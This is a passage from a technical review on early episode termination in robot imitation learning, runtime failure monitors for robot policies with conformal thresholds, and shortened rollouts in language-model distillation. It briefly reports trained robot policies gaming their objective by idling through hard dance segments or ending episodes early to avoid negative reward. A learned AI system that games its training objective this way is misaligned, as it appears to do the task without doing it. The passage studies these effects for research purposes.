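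If the robot's height may differ from the recording by at most 25 centimetres, a training episode ends before a falling robot is on the ground. For example, when the pelvis in the recording is 70 centimetres above the floor, the episode ends once the robot's pelvis has sunk to 45. But the limit can also end an episode when the robot merely crouches too early, an error it could easily correct.

Tasks with objects need further limits, because the robot can match its own demonstrated movements perfectly while the object stays on the floor. *SimGenHOI* ends an episode when points on the object are on average more than 0.5 metres from their intended positions, or when an expected contact has been missing for more than ten consecutive frames. *HDMI* also has limits for the object's position and for lost contact.

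Ending episodes early can improve training, but it can also distort a test. If a test episode stops at the first failure, a policy that always fails at a jump in the third second is measured only on the two easy seconds before it, so it gets a lower average error than a policy that lands the jump badly and carries on. *HIGenNTO* (2026) avoids this bias by recording where an episode would have ended and letting the robot continue to the last frame.

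### When leaving early pays

Ending an episode early raises the total reward if the rewards the policy misses are negative, and lowers it if they are positive. Suppose every step gives a reward of −1, as in a task where the robot should finish quickly, and the horizon is 100 steps. A policy that leaves the supervisor's states at step 10 gets a total of −10, while one that keeps trying for all 100 steps gets −100. Training therefore teaches the robot to leave the supervisor's states as soon as it can.

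If each step earned 1 instead, leaving at step 10 would forfeit 90. Adding the same constant to every reward makes no difference when all episodes have the same length, but when episodes can end early, it can turn a penalty for leaving into an incentive to leave.

*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes two small test tasks designed to expose this error. In both, the policy can move back and forth between two states until the horizon or go to a third state that ends the episode. Every step gives a reward of +1 in one task, so the policy should continue, and −1 in the other, so it should end the episode.

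The problem is easy to miss when the reward is learned. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a classifier to distinguish the supervisor's steps from the policy's and turns the classifier's output into a reward. If D is the estimated probability that a step came from the supervisor, log D and −log(1 − D) both rise as the imitation improves, but log D is always negative and −log(1 − D) is always positive.

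Freire and colleagues tested three implementations of GAIL. Two of them matched the supervisor in the +1 task but did worse than random actions in the −1 task. The third succeeded in the −1 task and failed in the +1 task. Each would score very well on a benchmark that suited its bias, such as a walking task in which good policies last longer.

The emergency stop and *DeepMimic* use rewards that are never negative, so a policy can't increase its total reward by ending an episode early. If a task needs negative rewards, the designer can penalize the policy for the missing steps. HALT does this by assigning a reward of −κ to every later step. A single penalty at the end also works if it is large enough. In the example with a reward of −1 per step, leaving at step 10 avoids a total of −90, so the penalty has to exceed 90.

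Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues (2019), in *Random Expert Distillation*, use a single penalty of this kind. Their ordinary reward is

r(s, a) = exp(−σ₁ × prediction error)

where the error comes from random network distillation, trained on the supervisor's states and actions. The reward is close to 1 for familiar behaviour and close to 0 for unfamiliar behaviour. When an episode ends, the policy receives a penalty if its last reward is below a set fraction of the average reward on the demonstrations. With an average of 0.9 and a fraction of one half, a crash that ends with a reward of 0.1 triggers the penalty, while reaching the end of the track with a reward of 0.8 doesn't. (The printed formula for the average has a minus sign that would stop the penalty from ever applying, presumably a misprint.)

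The paper uses the penalty only in a driving simulation, where the policy had to avoid obstacles after a single human demonstration. Over five runs, the car covered an average of 4,825 units of a 7,485-unit track before a collision, compared with 1,033 for behaviour cloning and 795 for GAIL. The paper doesn't compare the method with and without the penalty, so it is unclear how much of this lead comes from the penalty rather than the ordinary reward.

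### A policy that never practises recovery

The more serious objection is that a policy can't learn to recover from states in which its training always stops. A robot trained to stay within 25 centimetres of a recording has no practice at 40 centimetres. If someone pushes it that far, its network has to extrapolate, just like a behaviour cloning policy outside its demonstrations. The ξH bound doesn't cover this either, because it measures only lost reward, and a fall that merely ends the reward in a simulator may break a real robot.

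A policy can still learn to recover from drift that stays within the threshold. Peng and colleagues never pushed their characters during training, yet the running character withstood a forward push of 720 newtons for a fifth of a second, and the walking character withstood 240 newtons. Peng and colleagues suspect that random variation in the policy's actions during training acted as a series of small pushes. Because only ground contact ended an episode, the characters could practise regaining their balance from almost any position short of a fall. For falls, the researchers trained separate policies on recordings of people getting up.

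Yang and colleagues kept the threshold but still let the robot practise beyond it. Once their robot exceeds a limit, each step has a 0.005 probability of ending the episode until the robot is back within the limits. At 50 steps a second, this gives it an average of 200 steps, or 4 seconds, which is about the time it needs to get up. The chance that it gets more than 200 steps is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%.

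They compared this rule with two others in simulation. One ended the episode after a fixed window of 200 consecutive steps beyond a limit. The other was their method without the random ending. They then pushed each trained robot 40 times during one dance, changing its speed by 5 metres per second each time, and counted how often it was following the dance again within 1,000 steps.

| Rule in training | Recovered to within 0.15 m | Recovered to within 0.25 m |
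|---|---|---|
| Without random ending | 55% | 62.5% |
| Random ending | 90% | 100% |
| Fixed window of 200 steps | 97.5% | 97.5% |

This supports the objection if the first row shows training that ended an episode as soon as it crossed a limit, as the paper's argument implies. But the paper doesn't state this, and removing the random ending could also mean that crossing a limit never ended an episode. The other two rules differ by only three pushes out of 40 at the stricter limit, which could be chance.

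As a side effect of the fixed window, some robots learned to skip hard movements. They stood still while the recording moved past a difficult part, then joined in again before the 200 steps were up. A recovery rate doesn't show this. Something similar happened when Yang and colleagues set the probability to zero, so that crossing a limit never ended an episode. The average position error rose from 49 to 56 millimetres, and the robot seemed to make easier movements in place of the recorded ones.

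Waiting longer before ending an episode therefore gives the policy more practice at recovery but also more opportunity to avoid the task. The random rule reduces this opportunity because any time spent beyond the limit risks ending the episode. A designer can also start some episodes in fallen positions, as *StableMimic* does, so that practice at getting up doesn't depend on how ordinary episodes end.

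*KungfuAthleteBot* (2026) ends an ordinary training episode after a single step in which the robot follows the recording badly, so the robot cannot wait out a difficult kick. In recovery episodes, it allows up to 150 such steps in a row, or 3 seconds, which gives the robot time to get back on its feet.

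## Alarms for robot policies in use

A needless stop in a simulator wastes only a moment of training, but on a working robot someone has to walk over, check for a problem and restart the task. Many recent monitors for finished policies therefore let the designer choose what share of good rollouts may be interrupted, and use a method called conformal prediction to turn that share into an alarm threshold.

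### A threshold from good rollouts

Suppose a designer has recorded 19 successful rollouts and has a score that tends to rise when something goes wrong. The designer sets the alarm threshold at the highest score reached in any of the 19. If a new successful rollout runs under the same conditions, nothing distinguishes it in advance from the others, so its highest score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 20. The chance that it ranks first and triggers a false alarm is therefore 1 in 20, or 5%.

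This argument doesn't depend on how the scores are distributed. It requires only that the old and new rollouts are interchangeable, a condition that statisticians call exchangeability. With N calibration rollouts and an allowed false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the peak with rank

k = (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

counting from the lowest. For 100 rollouts and α = 5%, that is the 96th. Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, use this rule for a surgical robot. It needs α to be at least 1/(N + 1), so ten rollouts can't support a false-alarm rate below about 9%.

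The 5% false-alarm rate is also an average over all the calibration sets the designer might have recorded. With 19 rollouts, there is a 14% chance (0.9^19) that every peak is low enough for the true false-alarm rate to exceed 10%. More rollouts reduce this risk.

The threshold has to be set from each rollout's peak score because an alarm at any step stops the whole rollout. If the designer instead pooled all the steps and set a threshold that 1% of them exceed, a good rollout of 100 steps would have 100 chances to trigger an alarm. If the steps were independent, the monitor would stop 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%, of good rollouts. To stop only 5%, the rate per step would have to be about 0.05%. Real scores change gradually, so false alarms tend to cluster and stop fewer rollouts than this. Using the peaks avoids having to estimate how many fewer.

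### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers only good rollouts. With this threshold, a random score unrelated to the robot would also keep false alarms to 5%, but it would catch only about 5% of failures. Agia (2026) points out in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* that guaranteeing failure detection would require failed rollouts for calibration as well. Even then, the guarantee would cover only failures like the recorded ones.

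Even with a 5% false-alarm rate, more than half of a monitor's alarms can be false. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 rollouts would succeed and that the monitor catches 80% of the 50 failures. It then raises 40 correct alarms and about 48 false ones. The share of alarms that are false grows as the policy improves.

The guarantee does not hold when conditions change, which is when a monitor is most useful. If someone moves a lamp or the factory switches to a slightly larger box, the new rollouts are no longer interchangeable with the old ones, and the monitor may stop all of them. Retraining the policy has the same effect.

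### FIPER: two scores that must agree

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) introduces FIPER, a monitor for policies that generate actions from random noise. Such a policy can produce different chunks of actions from the same image. FIPER raises an alarm only if two scores are high at the same time.

One alarm is a drift score that applies random network distillation, the novelty measure that RND-DAgger uses, to the policy's internal summary of its camera images and the robot's position. The score's training data are successful rollouts of the policy rather than the supervisor's demonstrations.

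The other score measures how scattered the policy's proposals are. At each decision, FIPER draws between 30 and 256 chunks, depending on the task. For each future step, it divides the space around the gripper into cells, counts how many proposals land in each cell and computes the entropy

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of proposals in a cell. The score is the sum of H over the steps in the chunk.

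Suppose the gripper can pass an obstacle on either side. If 16 of 32 proposals land in one cell on the left and the other 16 in one cell on the right, the entropy is 1 bit. If all 32 land in different cells, it is 5 bits. The variance could be larger in the first case because the two groups are far apart, even though the proposals form two clear plans, either of which would work.

FIPER sums each score over a window of recent steps, since a policy can often cope with a single odd image. It raises an alarm only when both sums exceed their thresholds, so it can't produce more false alarms than either score would alone. If each threshold has a false-alarm rate of at most α, the combination does too. If one sum were enough to raise the alarm, the rate could reach 2α.

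Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on five tasks. In simulation, a robot arm pushed blocks into boxes or stacked them, and a separate policy solved the task with the T-shaped block. In the real world, an arm folded a rope into a pretzel and a mobile robot pushed a chair under a table. They used 50 successful rollouts for training and calibration on each simulated task and 10 on each real one. To provoke failures, they changed the sizes and positions of objects. In some rollouts they also twisted the rope around its own axis, so that it sprang back after the robot had laid down one end, which could not be predicted from the first image.

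They compared FIPER with four other monitors, among them STAC, which Agia and colleagues first published in 2024. STAC also draws many chunks at each decision, then measures the statistical distance between the new chunks and the previous ones over the steps where they overlap. Comparing whole sets of chunks makes STAC less sensitive to random choices than the TIDE score in Rewind-IL, which compares two single plans and can jump when a policy merely picks the other side of an obstacle.

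The table gives averages over the five tasks. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures that the monitor flags and the share of successful rollouts that it doesn't flag, so guessing gives 0.5. Alarm time is a fraction of the maximum rollout length and covers only the failures that the monitor flagged.

| Monitor | What the score measures | Balanced accuracy | Time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
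| PCA-kmeans | Distance of the image features from known clusters | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| RND-A | Novelty of the proposed actions | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| STAC | Change between successive proposals | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| logpZO | How improbable the image features are | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| FIPER, drift score only | Novelty of the image features | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| FIPER, entropy only | Scatter of the proposed actions | 0.74 | 0.25 |
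| FIPER | Both | 0.78 | 0.30 |

PCA-kmeans raises alarms so early because it stops about three quarters of good rollouts. FIPER has the best average, but its advantage over its own entropy score comes almost entirely from the real tasks. On the three simulated tasks, entropy alone reached 0.65, 0.73 and 0.71, and using both scores changed only the first, to 0.66. On the chair task, adding the drift score raised accuracy from 0.80 to 0.96, but there were only 20 test rollouts. The evidence that an alarm should require both scores is therefore weaker than the average suggests.

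The alarm time also differs from the detection delay. It is measured from the start of the rollout, and nobody marked when each rollout began to go wrong, so an alarm at 0.30 may come before the robot's mistake or well after it.

These comparisons depend considerably on the choice of settings. Agia reports a balanced accuracy of over 90% for STAC on the T-shaped block, while Römer and colleagues measured 71% on rollouts from the same dataset. Agia adds up the score from the start of the rollout, whereas Römer and colleagues used a window of 15 decisions. They found that running totals can raise accuracy but delay the alarm, because they identify failed rollouts mainly by their greater length. For every monitor, they chose the window and threshold type that performed best across the test tasks. This is fair to the competing monitors, but a user without recorded failures couldn't choose settings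 this way.

### Constant and moving thresholds

In a good rollout, the score may stay around 2 while the arm crosses open space and rise to 8 during a difficult grasp. A constant threshold has to be above 8, so a score of 6 in open space does not trigger an alarm. A moving threshold follows the score's usual rise and fall, and could be 4 in open space and 10 during the grasp.

The conformal version of a moving threshold is called a band. One part of the calibration rollouts gives the average score μ(t) at each step t. For each remaining rollout, the designer finds the largest deviation from that average at any step, and a high quantile of these deviations gives the width b of the band:

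threshold at step t = μ(t) + b

The band can also be wider at times when good rollouts differ more. Each rollout again contributes a single number, so the guarantee still covers whole rollouts.

A simpler moving threshold takes a quantile of the scores at each step separately. It brings back the problem of the 100 chances. Römer and colleagues tested all three types with FIPER:

| Threshold | Guarantee for whole rollouts | Failures caught | Good rollouts stopped | Time of alarm |
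|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Yes | 59% | 13% | 0.45 |
| Band | Yes | 72% | 16% | 0.47 |
| Separate for each step | No | 91% | 35% | 0.30 |

FIPER's accuracy of 0.78 and alarm time of 0.30 come from the separate thresholds in the last row, which have no guarantee. The band has the same accuracy and raises fewer false alarms, but it misses more failures and raises the alarm later. Römer and colleagues preferred the separate thresholds because they did best on a combined measure that scores earlier alarms higher.

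The results are averages over allowed false-alarm rates from 1% to 10%, or 5.5% on average, yet the two thresholds with a guarantee stopped 13% and 16% of good rollouts. This doesn't contradict the proof, because most of the test rollouts were run under deliberately changed conditions, which the guarantee doesn't cover. Römer and colleagues also used the same successful rollouts to train the drift score and to set its threshold. They acknowledge that the proof strictly requires separate sets, since a network's error is usually lower on its own training data. On the real tasks, ten rollouts were too few for nearly all of the allowed false-alarm rates.

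When either score could raise the alarm, the constant threshold caught 93% of failures, at an average time of 0.20, but stopped 57% of good rollouts. Römer and colleagues suggest this version for robots that could injure someone or break something expensive.

A moving threshold, like Lee and colleagues' separate estimators for each time step, works well only if the robot proceeds through the task at about the same pace as in the recorded rollouts.

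### SAFE: learning failure from other tasks

FIPER needs new calibration rollouts for every task. That is impractical for a vision-language-action model, a large policy that receives camera images and a written instruction and may get a new instruction every few minutes. *SAFE* (2025) cites evaluations in which such models succeed in 80–90% of rollouts on familiar tasks but only 30–60% on new ones. Because these models are meant to handle new tasks, a monitor that raised an alarm at everything new would be of little use.

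SAFE learns from failures as well as successes. Its input is the vector from the policy's last internal layer, which the policy then turns into an action. In plots of these vectors for π0-FAST, one of the models tested, failing rollouts from different tasks appeared to end up in the same region. In one example, the vectors entered that region when the robot dropped a pot.

The simpler of SAFE's two versions uses a small network g that gives each step a value between 0 and 1. The score is the running total:

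s(t) = σ(g(e₁)) + σ(g(e₂)) + … + σ(g(eₜ))

Here eᵢ is the internal vector at step i, and σ maps the network's output to a value between 0 and 1. Training pushes the total towards t in failed rollouts and towards 0 in successful ones. The labels apply to whole rollouts, so nobody has to mark when a failure began. This means that the faultless first steps of a failed rollout are also labelled as failure, but similar steps in successful rollouts are labelled as success, which counteracts the effect. The second version uses a recurrent network, which has a memory of earlier steps, and its score stays between 0 and 1.

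Both versions produce risk scores, but the running total also needs a threshold that rises over time. Suppose each step adds 0.1 in a good rollout and 0.5 in a bad one. A good rollout totals 20 after 200 steps, so a constant threshold must be at least 20 to avoid false alarms, and a bad rollout takes 40 steps to reach it. A band that allows 3 more than the average good rollout's total at each step catches the bad rollout at step 8. SAFE uses a conformal band for this reason.

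The researchers tested SAFE with OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST on ten long simulated tasks, three of which they kept out of SAFE's training. They also tested it with a version of π0 on a second simulated benchmark. On a real arm, they ran π0-FAST on 13 tasks, again holding out three, and collected 30 successes and 30 failures for each task.

Their main measure, ROC-AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen failed rollout reaches a higher peak score than a randomly chosen successful one. It doesn't depend on any threshold, and a score that is no better than chance gets 50%.

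| Monitor | ROC-AUC, tasks seen in training | ROC-AUC, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE, running total | 81.4% | 78.0% |
| SAFE, recurrent network | 82.3% | 77.0% |
| Cosine distance to nearest successes and failures | 81.3% | 73.9% |
| logpZO | 79.7% | 71.0% |
| Random network distillation | 74.6% | 66.0% |
| STAC, ten samples | 63.5% | 65.1% |

The figures are averages over the simulated settings. STAC's average leaves out OpenVLA, because STAC doesn't apply to a policy that predicts one action at a time. The researchers adapted the other baselines in the table to learn from failures, as SAFE does. On tasks seen in training, comparing the internal vector with stored examples worked almost as well as SAFE. On unseen tasks, SAFE was about 4 points ahead. Its lead came from OpenVLA and the second benchmark, while another monitor did slightly better with π0 and π0-FAST on the long tasks.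 SAFE still ranks more than a fifth of the pairs the wrong way round on unseen tasks, and changing the threshold can't correct this.

SAFE adds less than a millisecond per decision. Drawing ten action chunks instead of one to compute a score like STAC's slowed π0 by a factor of 1.5 and π0-FAST by a factor of 2.2. Römer and colleagues leave extending FIPER to such large models for future work.

The researchers also marked by hand when each failed rollout went wrong. *SAFE* concludes that the monitor can detect failures early, potentially before they happen. Its two examples of failures on the real arm are less impressive because one alarm came after the policy had frozen and the other after the object had slipped from the gripper.

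The false-alarm guarantee doesn't hold for unseen tasks, because SAFE sets its band using successful rollouts of the seen tasks, and typical scores may differ on a new task. For unseen tasks, α is best treated as a sensitivity setting rather than a guaranteed false-alarm rate.

### Alarms for harmless novelty

Agia measured how drift scores respond when a policy succeeds under unfamiliar conditions. Two simulated robots had to close boxes with sizes and proportions absent from the demonstrations. The policy succeeded in 41% of rollouts, and three drift scores based on image features raised an alarm in all of these. STAC, which measures how consistent the policy's plan stays, raised no alarm in 93% of the successes and detected 99% of the failures. It raised few false alarms because a policy that can handle the new box keeps to a consistent plan.

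Another approach is to keep the drift score and ask a second model whether the novelty matters. Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026), in *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering*, do this with a monitor called FIDeL, which works in three stages:

1. FIDeL divides the camera image into patches and compares their features with those at each time step of the demonstrations. The cost of the closest match is the drift score. Because FIDeL searches for the best-matching time step, a slow robot doesn't automatically look abnormal.
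2. Each patch has its own conformal threshold at each time step. FIDeL flags the image if the share of patches above their thresholds exceeds a limit set by the user.
3. A vision-language model, Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters, receives the flagged image, the matching image from the demonstrations, a map of the suspicious patches and a description of the task. It decides whether the change is harmless or a failure.

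Rolland and colleagues tested FIDeL on recordings of ten household and workshop tasks. The recordings included harmless changes, such as a person walking past in the background, and failures, such as a spilled cup. The researchers also tested FIDeL on a real robot running a learned soldering policy, where loose screws in the work area counted as harmless and dropping the soldering iron counted as a failure.

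On the soldering task, the first two stages were good at finding anything unusual. When Rolland and colleagues counted only real failures, the share of normal images that these stages did not flag fell by 23 percentage points. The filter recovered much of this loss. The complete monitor flagged 85.8% of the images that showed a failure and did not flag 74.8% of the others. On the ten recorded tasks, it was about 17 points more accurate than existing monitors.

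These rates are per image, however. A monitor that wrongly flags a quarter of harmless images would interrupt nearly every long rollout if the robot stopped at the first flag. Waiting for several flags in a row would reduce false stops but delay detection.

The filter also removed a few correct alarms, so the monitor missed some failures that the drift score had caught. Rolland and colleagues say the vision-language model needs a lot of computation and warn that frequent alarms would slow the monitor down, but they don't report the time per query. In Agia's experiments, a cloud-based model that judged videos of the robot took 14 seconds on average to answer. A small model on a local computer may be much faster. Still, the delay matters most when the alarm is real, because the robot either keeps moving while the model decides or has to pause for every harmless change.

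### Failures in familiar states

Alarms can also miss failures that look normal. FIDeL can miss a robot that presses the right buttons in the wrong order, since each image resembles one from the demonstrations. When the policy failed while keeping to a consistent plan, for example by stalling or drifting away from the object, STAC caught only 44% of failures. Agia therefore combined STAC with a vision-language model that checks a video of the rollout for progress on the task. The robot stops if either raises an alarm. Together they caught 93% of these failures, with 7 percentage points more false alarms. The vision-language model's slow responses matter less here because a stalled robot is seldom an emergency.

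In 10 failed and 10 successful rollouts of the real chair task, STAC caught 8 of the failures, the vision-language model caught 9, and the two together caught all 10 with one false alarm.

*TAIL-Safe* (Ahmed and Begum, 2026) scores the predicted outcome instead of the distance from the data. Its monitor first rates the current state and action on three criteria: whether the object is visible to the camera, whether the image resembles the demonstrations, and whether the gripper is well placed for a grasp. A network weights these criteria by the stage of the task, because the gripper hides the object during the grasp. The result, h, is positive if the situation is acceptable.

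A second network estimates the worst value of h from now until the end of the rollout:

Q(s, a) = the smaller of h(s, a) and γ × Q(s′, π(s′))

Here s′ is the next state and γ is a discount for time. Suppose the next four values of h are 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and −0.2. Without the discount, Q is already −0.2 at the first of these steps, so the alarm can come three steps before the situation turns bad. ThriftyDAgger's risk score is also predictive, but it estimates the chance of eventual success, whereas Q estimates how bad the worst moment along the way will be.

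Training Q requires failures, which are dangerous to collect on a real robot. Ahmed and Begum built a visual copy of the workspace from 100 photographs, which took about 20 minutes. They ran the policy in this copy about 500 times per task with displaced objects and added noise, and roughly 40% of these rollouts failed.

TAIL-Safe compared its score with the disagreement among five policies trained from different random seeds. On 480 rollouts of a task in which the robot picks up a piece of candy, the score distinguished safe from unsafe states with a ROC-AUC of 99.9%. Disagreement reached 52.5%, hardly better than chance. The policies tended to agree on the same wrong action.

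Prediction explains only part of that gap, because the current value of h alone also reached 99.9%. In this dataset, most unsafe states were apparently recognisable as soon as they occurred. Prediction helped in states that still looked fine but came before a failure, where Q separated good rollouts from bad about three times as well as h did. On average, the alarm came 8.2 steps, or 0.41 seconds, ahead. That is enough time for the robot to make a small correction but hardly enough for a person to take over.

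TAIL-Safe wrongly classified 1.58% of safe states as unsafe. If those errors were independent, about 70% of good rollouts of around 80 steps would contain a false alarm. This is tolerable because an alarm only makes the robot adjust its next action. With these adjustments, the real robot's success rate rose from 20–25% to 100% on two tasks, with 50 rollouts each. The objects were always within 5 centimetres and 30 degrees of their usual positions, the same range as in training, and Ahmed and Begum report that the score becomes unreliable outside it. They also found that the visual copy doesn't simulate contact properly and predicted success for 8% of the grasps that failed in reality.

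Huang and colleagues' surgical monitor detects failures from how one image changes to the next. If the camera freezes while the instrument is moving, every frame still looks like one from the demonstrations, but the image no longer changes with the commands. The monitor uses a world model, a network that learns what usually follows a sequence of actions. It takes four recent images and the next four commands, and its score is higher when the image that follows is less probable. Like FIPER, it needs no examples of failure for training, but it can also detect an instrument that doesn't move as commanded, which FIPER can't. This happens with surgical instruments because cables drive them.

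Huang and colleagues tested the monitor on two simulated tasks and two on a real surgical robot, including picking up a needle and pulling back tissue. With the camera on the robot's wrist, it caught 95.6% of failures and stopped 2.5% of good rollouts. Averaged over four training runs with different seeds, it caught 93.4% of failures and stopped 4.7% of good rollouts. The researchers also marked when each failure began. For the failures that the monitor caught, the detection delay averaged 0.98 seconds, or about ten steps on the real robot. In that time a gripper can drop a needle or pull too hard on tissue. The policy produced only 90 of the 320 failures by itself. The researchers induced the other 230, for example by opening the gripper or moving the tissue, and such sudden disturbances may be easier to detect than a policy that slowly goes wrong.

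## Cutting rollouts short when one language model learns from another

A monitor on a working robot has to let good rollouts finish. But when one language model learns from another, a rollout is only text, so a designer can cut every rollout short if that saves compute or improves training. The usual method is on-policy distillation, in which a small model (the student) learns from a stronger one (the supervisor). The student writes an answer, and the supervisor scores each token (a word or part of a word) given the prompt and the student's text so far.

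### Scoring the student's own text

The student is the policy. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, the action is the next token, and the rollout is the whole answer. The rollout ends when the student produces an end token or reaches the length limit, the horizon T. The student can't delete a token, though it can write a correction later.

At each position, both models assign a probability to every possible next token. Let π be the student, π* the supervisor, x the prompt and yₜ the token at position t. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Less is More*, give the loss as

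loss = average over the student's answers of Σ KL(π(· | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ‖ π*(· | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)) for t = 1 to T

The KL divergence is the sum of π(v) × log(π(v)/π*(v)) over all tokens v. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and large when the student assigns high probability to tokens that are unlikely under the supervisor. Suppose the student gives "12" a probability of 0.7 and "15" a probability of 0.3, while the supervisor gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The divergence is about 1.03. If the student's probabilities change to 0.2 and 0.8, the divergence falls to about 0.04.

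As in DAgger, the student trains on states it reaches itself. The labels take no human effort, and the supervisor can score a finished answer in one pass. Generating the answer is much slower because the student produces its tokens one at a time. In one of Zhou and colleagues' set-ups, generation took 180 of the 194 seconds in each training step.

### The supervisor meets unfamiliar states too

DAgger's guarantee assumes that the supervisor gives the right action in every state the policy reaches. Human supervisors already fall short of this when they label without feedback. A language model supervisor may also fall short, because it would rarely have written the student's text itself. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the supervisor then tends to continue the text in the same way instead of correcting it.

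One experiment tested how well a supervisor model could finish answers that a student model had begun. It used MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, with Qwen3-1.7B as the supervisor and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B as the student.

| Who writes the answer | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Supervisor alone | 65.30% |
| Student for 100 tokens, then supervisor | 62.70% |
| Student for 300 tokens, then supervisor | 51.75% |
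| Student alone | 50.95% |

The proof of DAgger's guarantee uses the same kind of mixed rollout. The first 300 student tokens account for 13.55 of the 14.35 points that separate the two models, although the student's answers average about 990 tokens.

The drop has two possible causes. The supervisor's scores may no longer penalise errors, or the student may have settled on a wrong approach within 300 tokens, so that the supervisor would have to start again. In the second case, the supervisor's scores could still be useful for training. The accuracy of the finished answer can't distinguish between these causes.

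*ADWIN* (2026) reports that the supervisor's probabilities spread over more tokens at later positions, and that student answers increasingly contain tokens outside the supervisor's most likely choices. In *Proposing Better Rollouts for On-Policy Distillation*, Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026) had the supervisor complete two answers at intervals during training, one begun by the student and one begun by the supervisor, and a separate model graded both. By the end of training, the student's beginning led to a clearly worse completion on about 24% of prompts. Chen and colleagues argue that the problem reinforces itself, because if the supervisor barely penalises a bad habit such as repetition, the student keeps the habit and it appears again in the next round of rollouts.

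### Keeping the first 100 tokens

As a remedy, Zhou and colleagues stop every rollout after N tokens, usually 100, and train only on those tokens. They trained for 200 steps with 16 problems per step, mostly with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

For the pair of models in the table, full rollouts raised the student's accuracy from 50.95% to 62.35%, and the 100-token cut raised it to 65.85%, slightly above the supervisor. Cuts at 50, 150 and 200 tokens gave similar accuracies, between 66% and 67%. A training step took 8 seconds instead of 194. These accuracies are from each method's best checkpoint on the test problems, but the 100-token cut led full rollouts by more at the last checkpoint, 65.85% to 61.20%.

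With LoRA, cutting rollouts short beat full rollouts on MATH-500 for all nine pairs of models, by 0.1 to 70 points. The largest margin came from a pair whose student fell from 73.8% to 5.4% with full rollouts. The two models in that pair divide text into tokens differently, so Zhou and colleagues had to match the tokens by their text, and errors in that matching may explain part of the drop. A smaller student that learned from a closely related model stayed at 69.2% with short rollouts but fell to 65.85% with full ones. When Zhou and colleagues trained all the weights of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B instead of using LoRA, full rollouts did better, reaching 58.2% compared with 56.2% for short ones.

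Training on the first 100 tokens also reduced the divergence at later positions by 30–40%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the opening of an answer sets the approach that the rest follows, so a student that learns to open well needs less correction afterwards.

They also tried selecting 100 tokens from each full rollout by other criteria. The 100 tokens with the highest divergence made up about 93% of the loss, but training on them raised accuracy only to 53.35%. Many of the largest disagreements were about formatting, such as the marks that open a formula. Training on the 100 tokens where the supervisor was least certain raised accuracy to 63.3%, which was still lower than training on the first 100.

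The method shortens the horizon of every rollout to a fixed N tokens, with no score or threshold for how far the student has drifted. With N = 100, an answer that goes wrong at token 20 and one that would stay correct for 2,000 tokens both stop at token 100. The right N can depend on how different the two models are. When a Gemma student learned from a Qwen supervisor, training was stable with 50 tokens but not with 100.

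### Answers that never end

In Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), *Does On-Policy Distillation Need to Complete Every Rollout?*, the same 100-token cut did much worse than full rollouts. The student was Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a model without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions, and the supervisor was Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. All runs shared 25 initial steps with full rollouts. The figures are average accuracies on five maths tests over three runs:

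| Training step | 25 | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rollouts | 23.4% | 24.1% | 26.9% | 28.5% | 28.1% | 30.1% |
| First 100 tokens only | 23.4% | 24.5% | 23.4% | 23.4% | 23.0% | 23.5% |

The fixed cut stopped helping after about 50 steps and finished 6.6 points behind. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the loss of the end token, which is cut from every rollout longer than 100 tokens. The student therefore gets almost no training on when to stop, much as a robot can't practise recovering from states where its training always ends.

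By step 250 of training with the fixed cut, the student's test answers averaged about 20,000 tokens, and 57% of them hit the length limit. After training with full rollouts, they averaged about 10,000 tokens, and about 20% hit the limit. With a limit of 32,768 tokens, these rounded figures imply that the answers that did end averaged roughly 3,000 tokens after the fixed cut and 4,000 after full rollouts. The overall average was higher after the fixed cut because more answers failed to end.

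That fits the explanation, but Zhang and colleagues did not test it separately, for example by adding a few complete endings to the training data. Full rollouts averaged about 9,500 tokens, so the cut also removed 99% of the text, including nearly all the reasoning.

### Cutting at a random position

Zhang and colleagues' own method, STOPD, also shortens rollouts but gives every position some chance of being included. Before each rollout, it draws a random position up to the maximum length L and rounds it up to the end of a block of K tokens. The student writes until it reaches that point or finishes. If an answer is long enough to have a token at position t, the chance that the rollout reaches it is

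pₜ = (L − K × number of complete blocks before t) / L

STOPD then multiplies that token's loss by 1/pₜ. For maths, L was 16,384 and K was 128:

| Position of the token | Chance of reaching it | Weight in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 128 | 1 | 1 |
| 8,193 | 1/2 | 2 |
| 16,257 to 16,384 | 1/128 | 128 |

Each position counts once on average, because the weight offsets the chance of missing it. The end token therefore keeps its normal influence wherever it falls. Without the blocks, a token at the last position would have a weight of 16,384 and could dominate an update.

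The total training signal is the same on average as with full rollouts, but noisier. The loss changed by about 7.5% from one step to the next, compared with 2.1% for full rollouts, and larger batches reduced this variation. If L is the length limit, cutting removes an average of about T²/(2L) tokens from a rollout that would have run to length T. That is about a quarter of an answer half as long as the limit, and nearly half of one that reaches it.

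In the maths experiment, STOPD generated 34% fewer tokens than full rollouts, trained 1.8 times as fast and finished at 29.4%, close to their 30.1%. With a 30-billion-parameter student, STOPD reached 57.2% and full rollouts reached 56.9%. The 1.8-fold speedup is far smaller than the 24-fold speedup from the fixed cut, because many STOPD rollouts still run for thousands of tokens.

STOPD doesn't react to drift either. On average, it gives the supervisor's late scores the same weight as full rollouts do, so any harm from those scores would remain.

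### How far the two studies disagree

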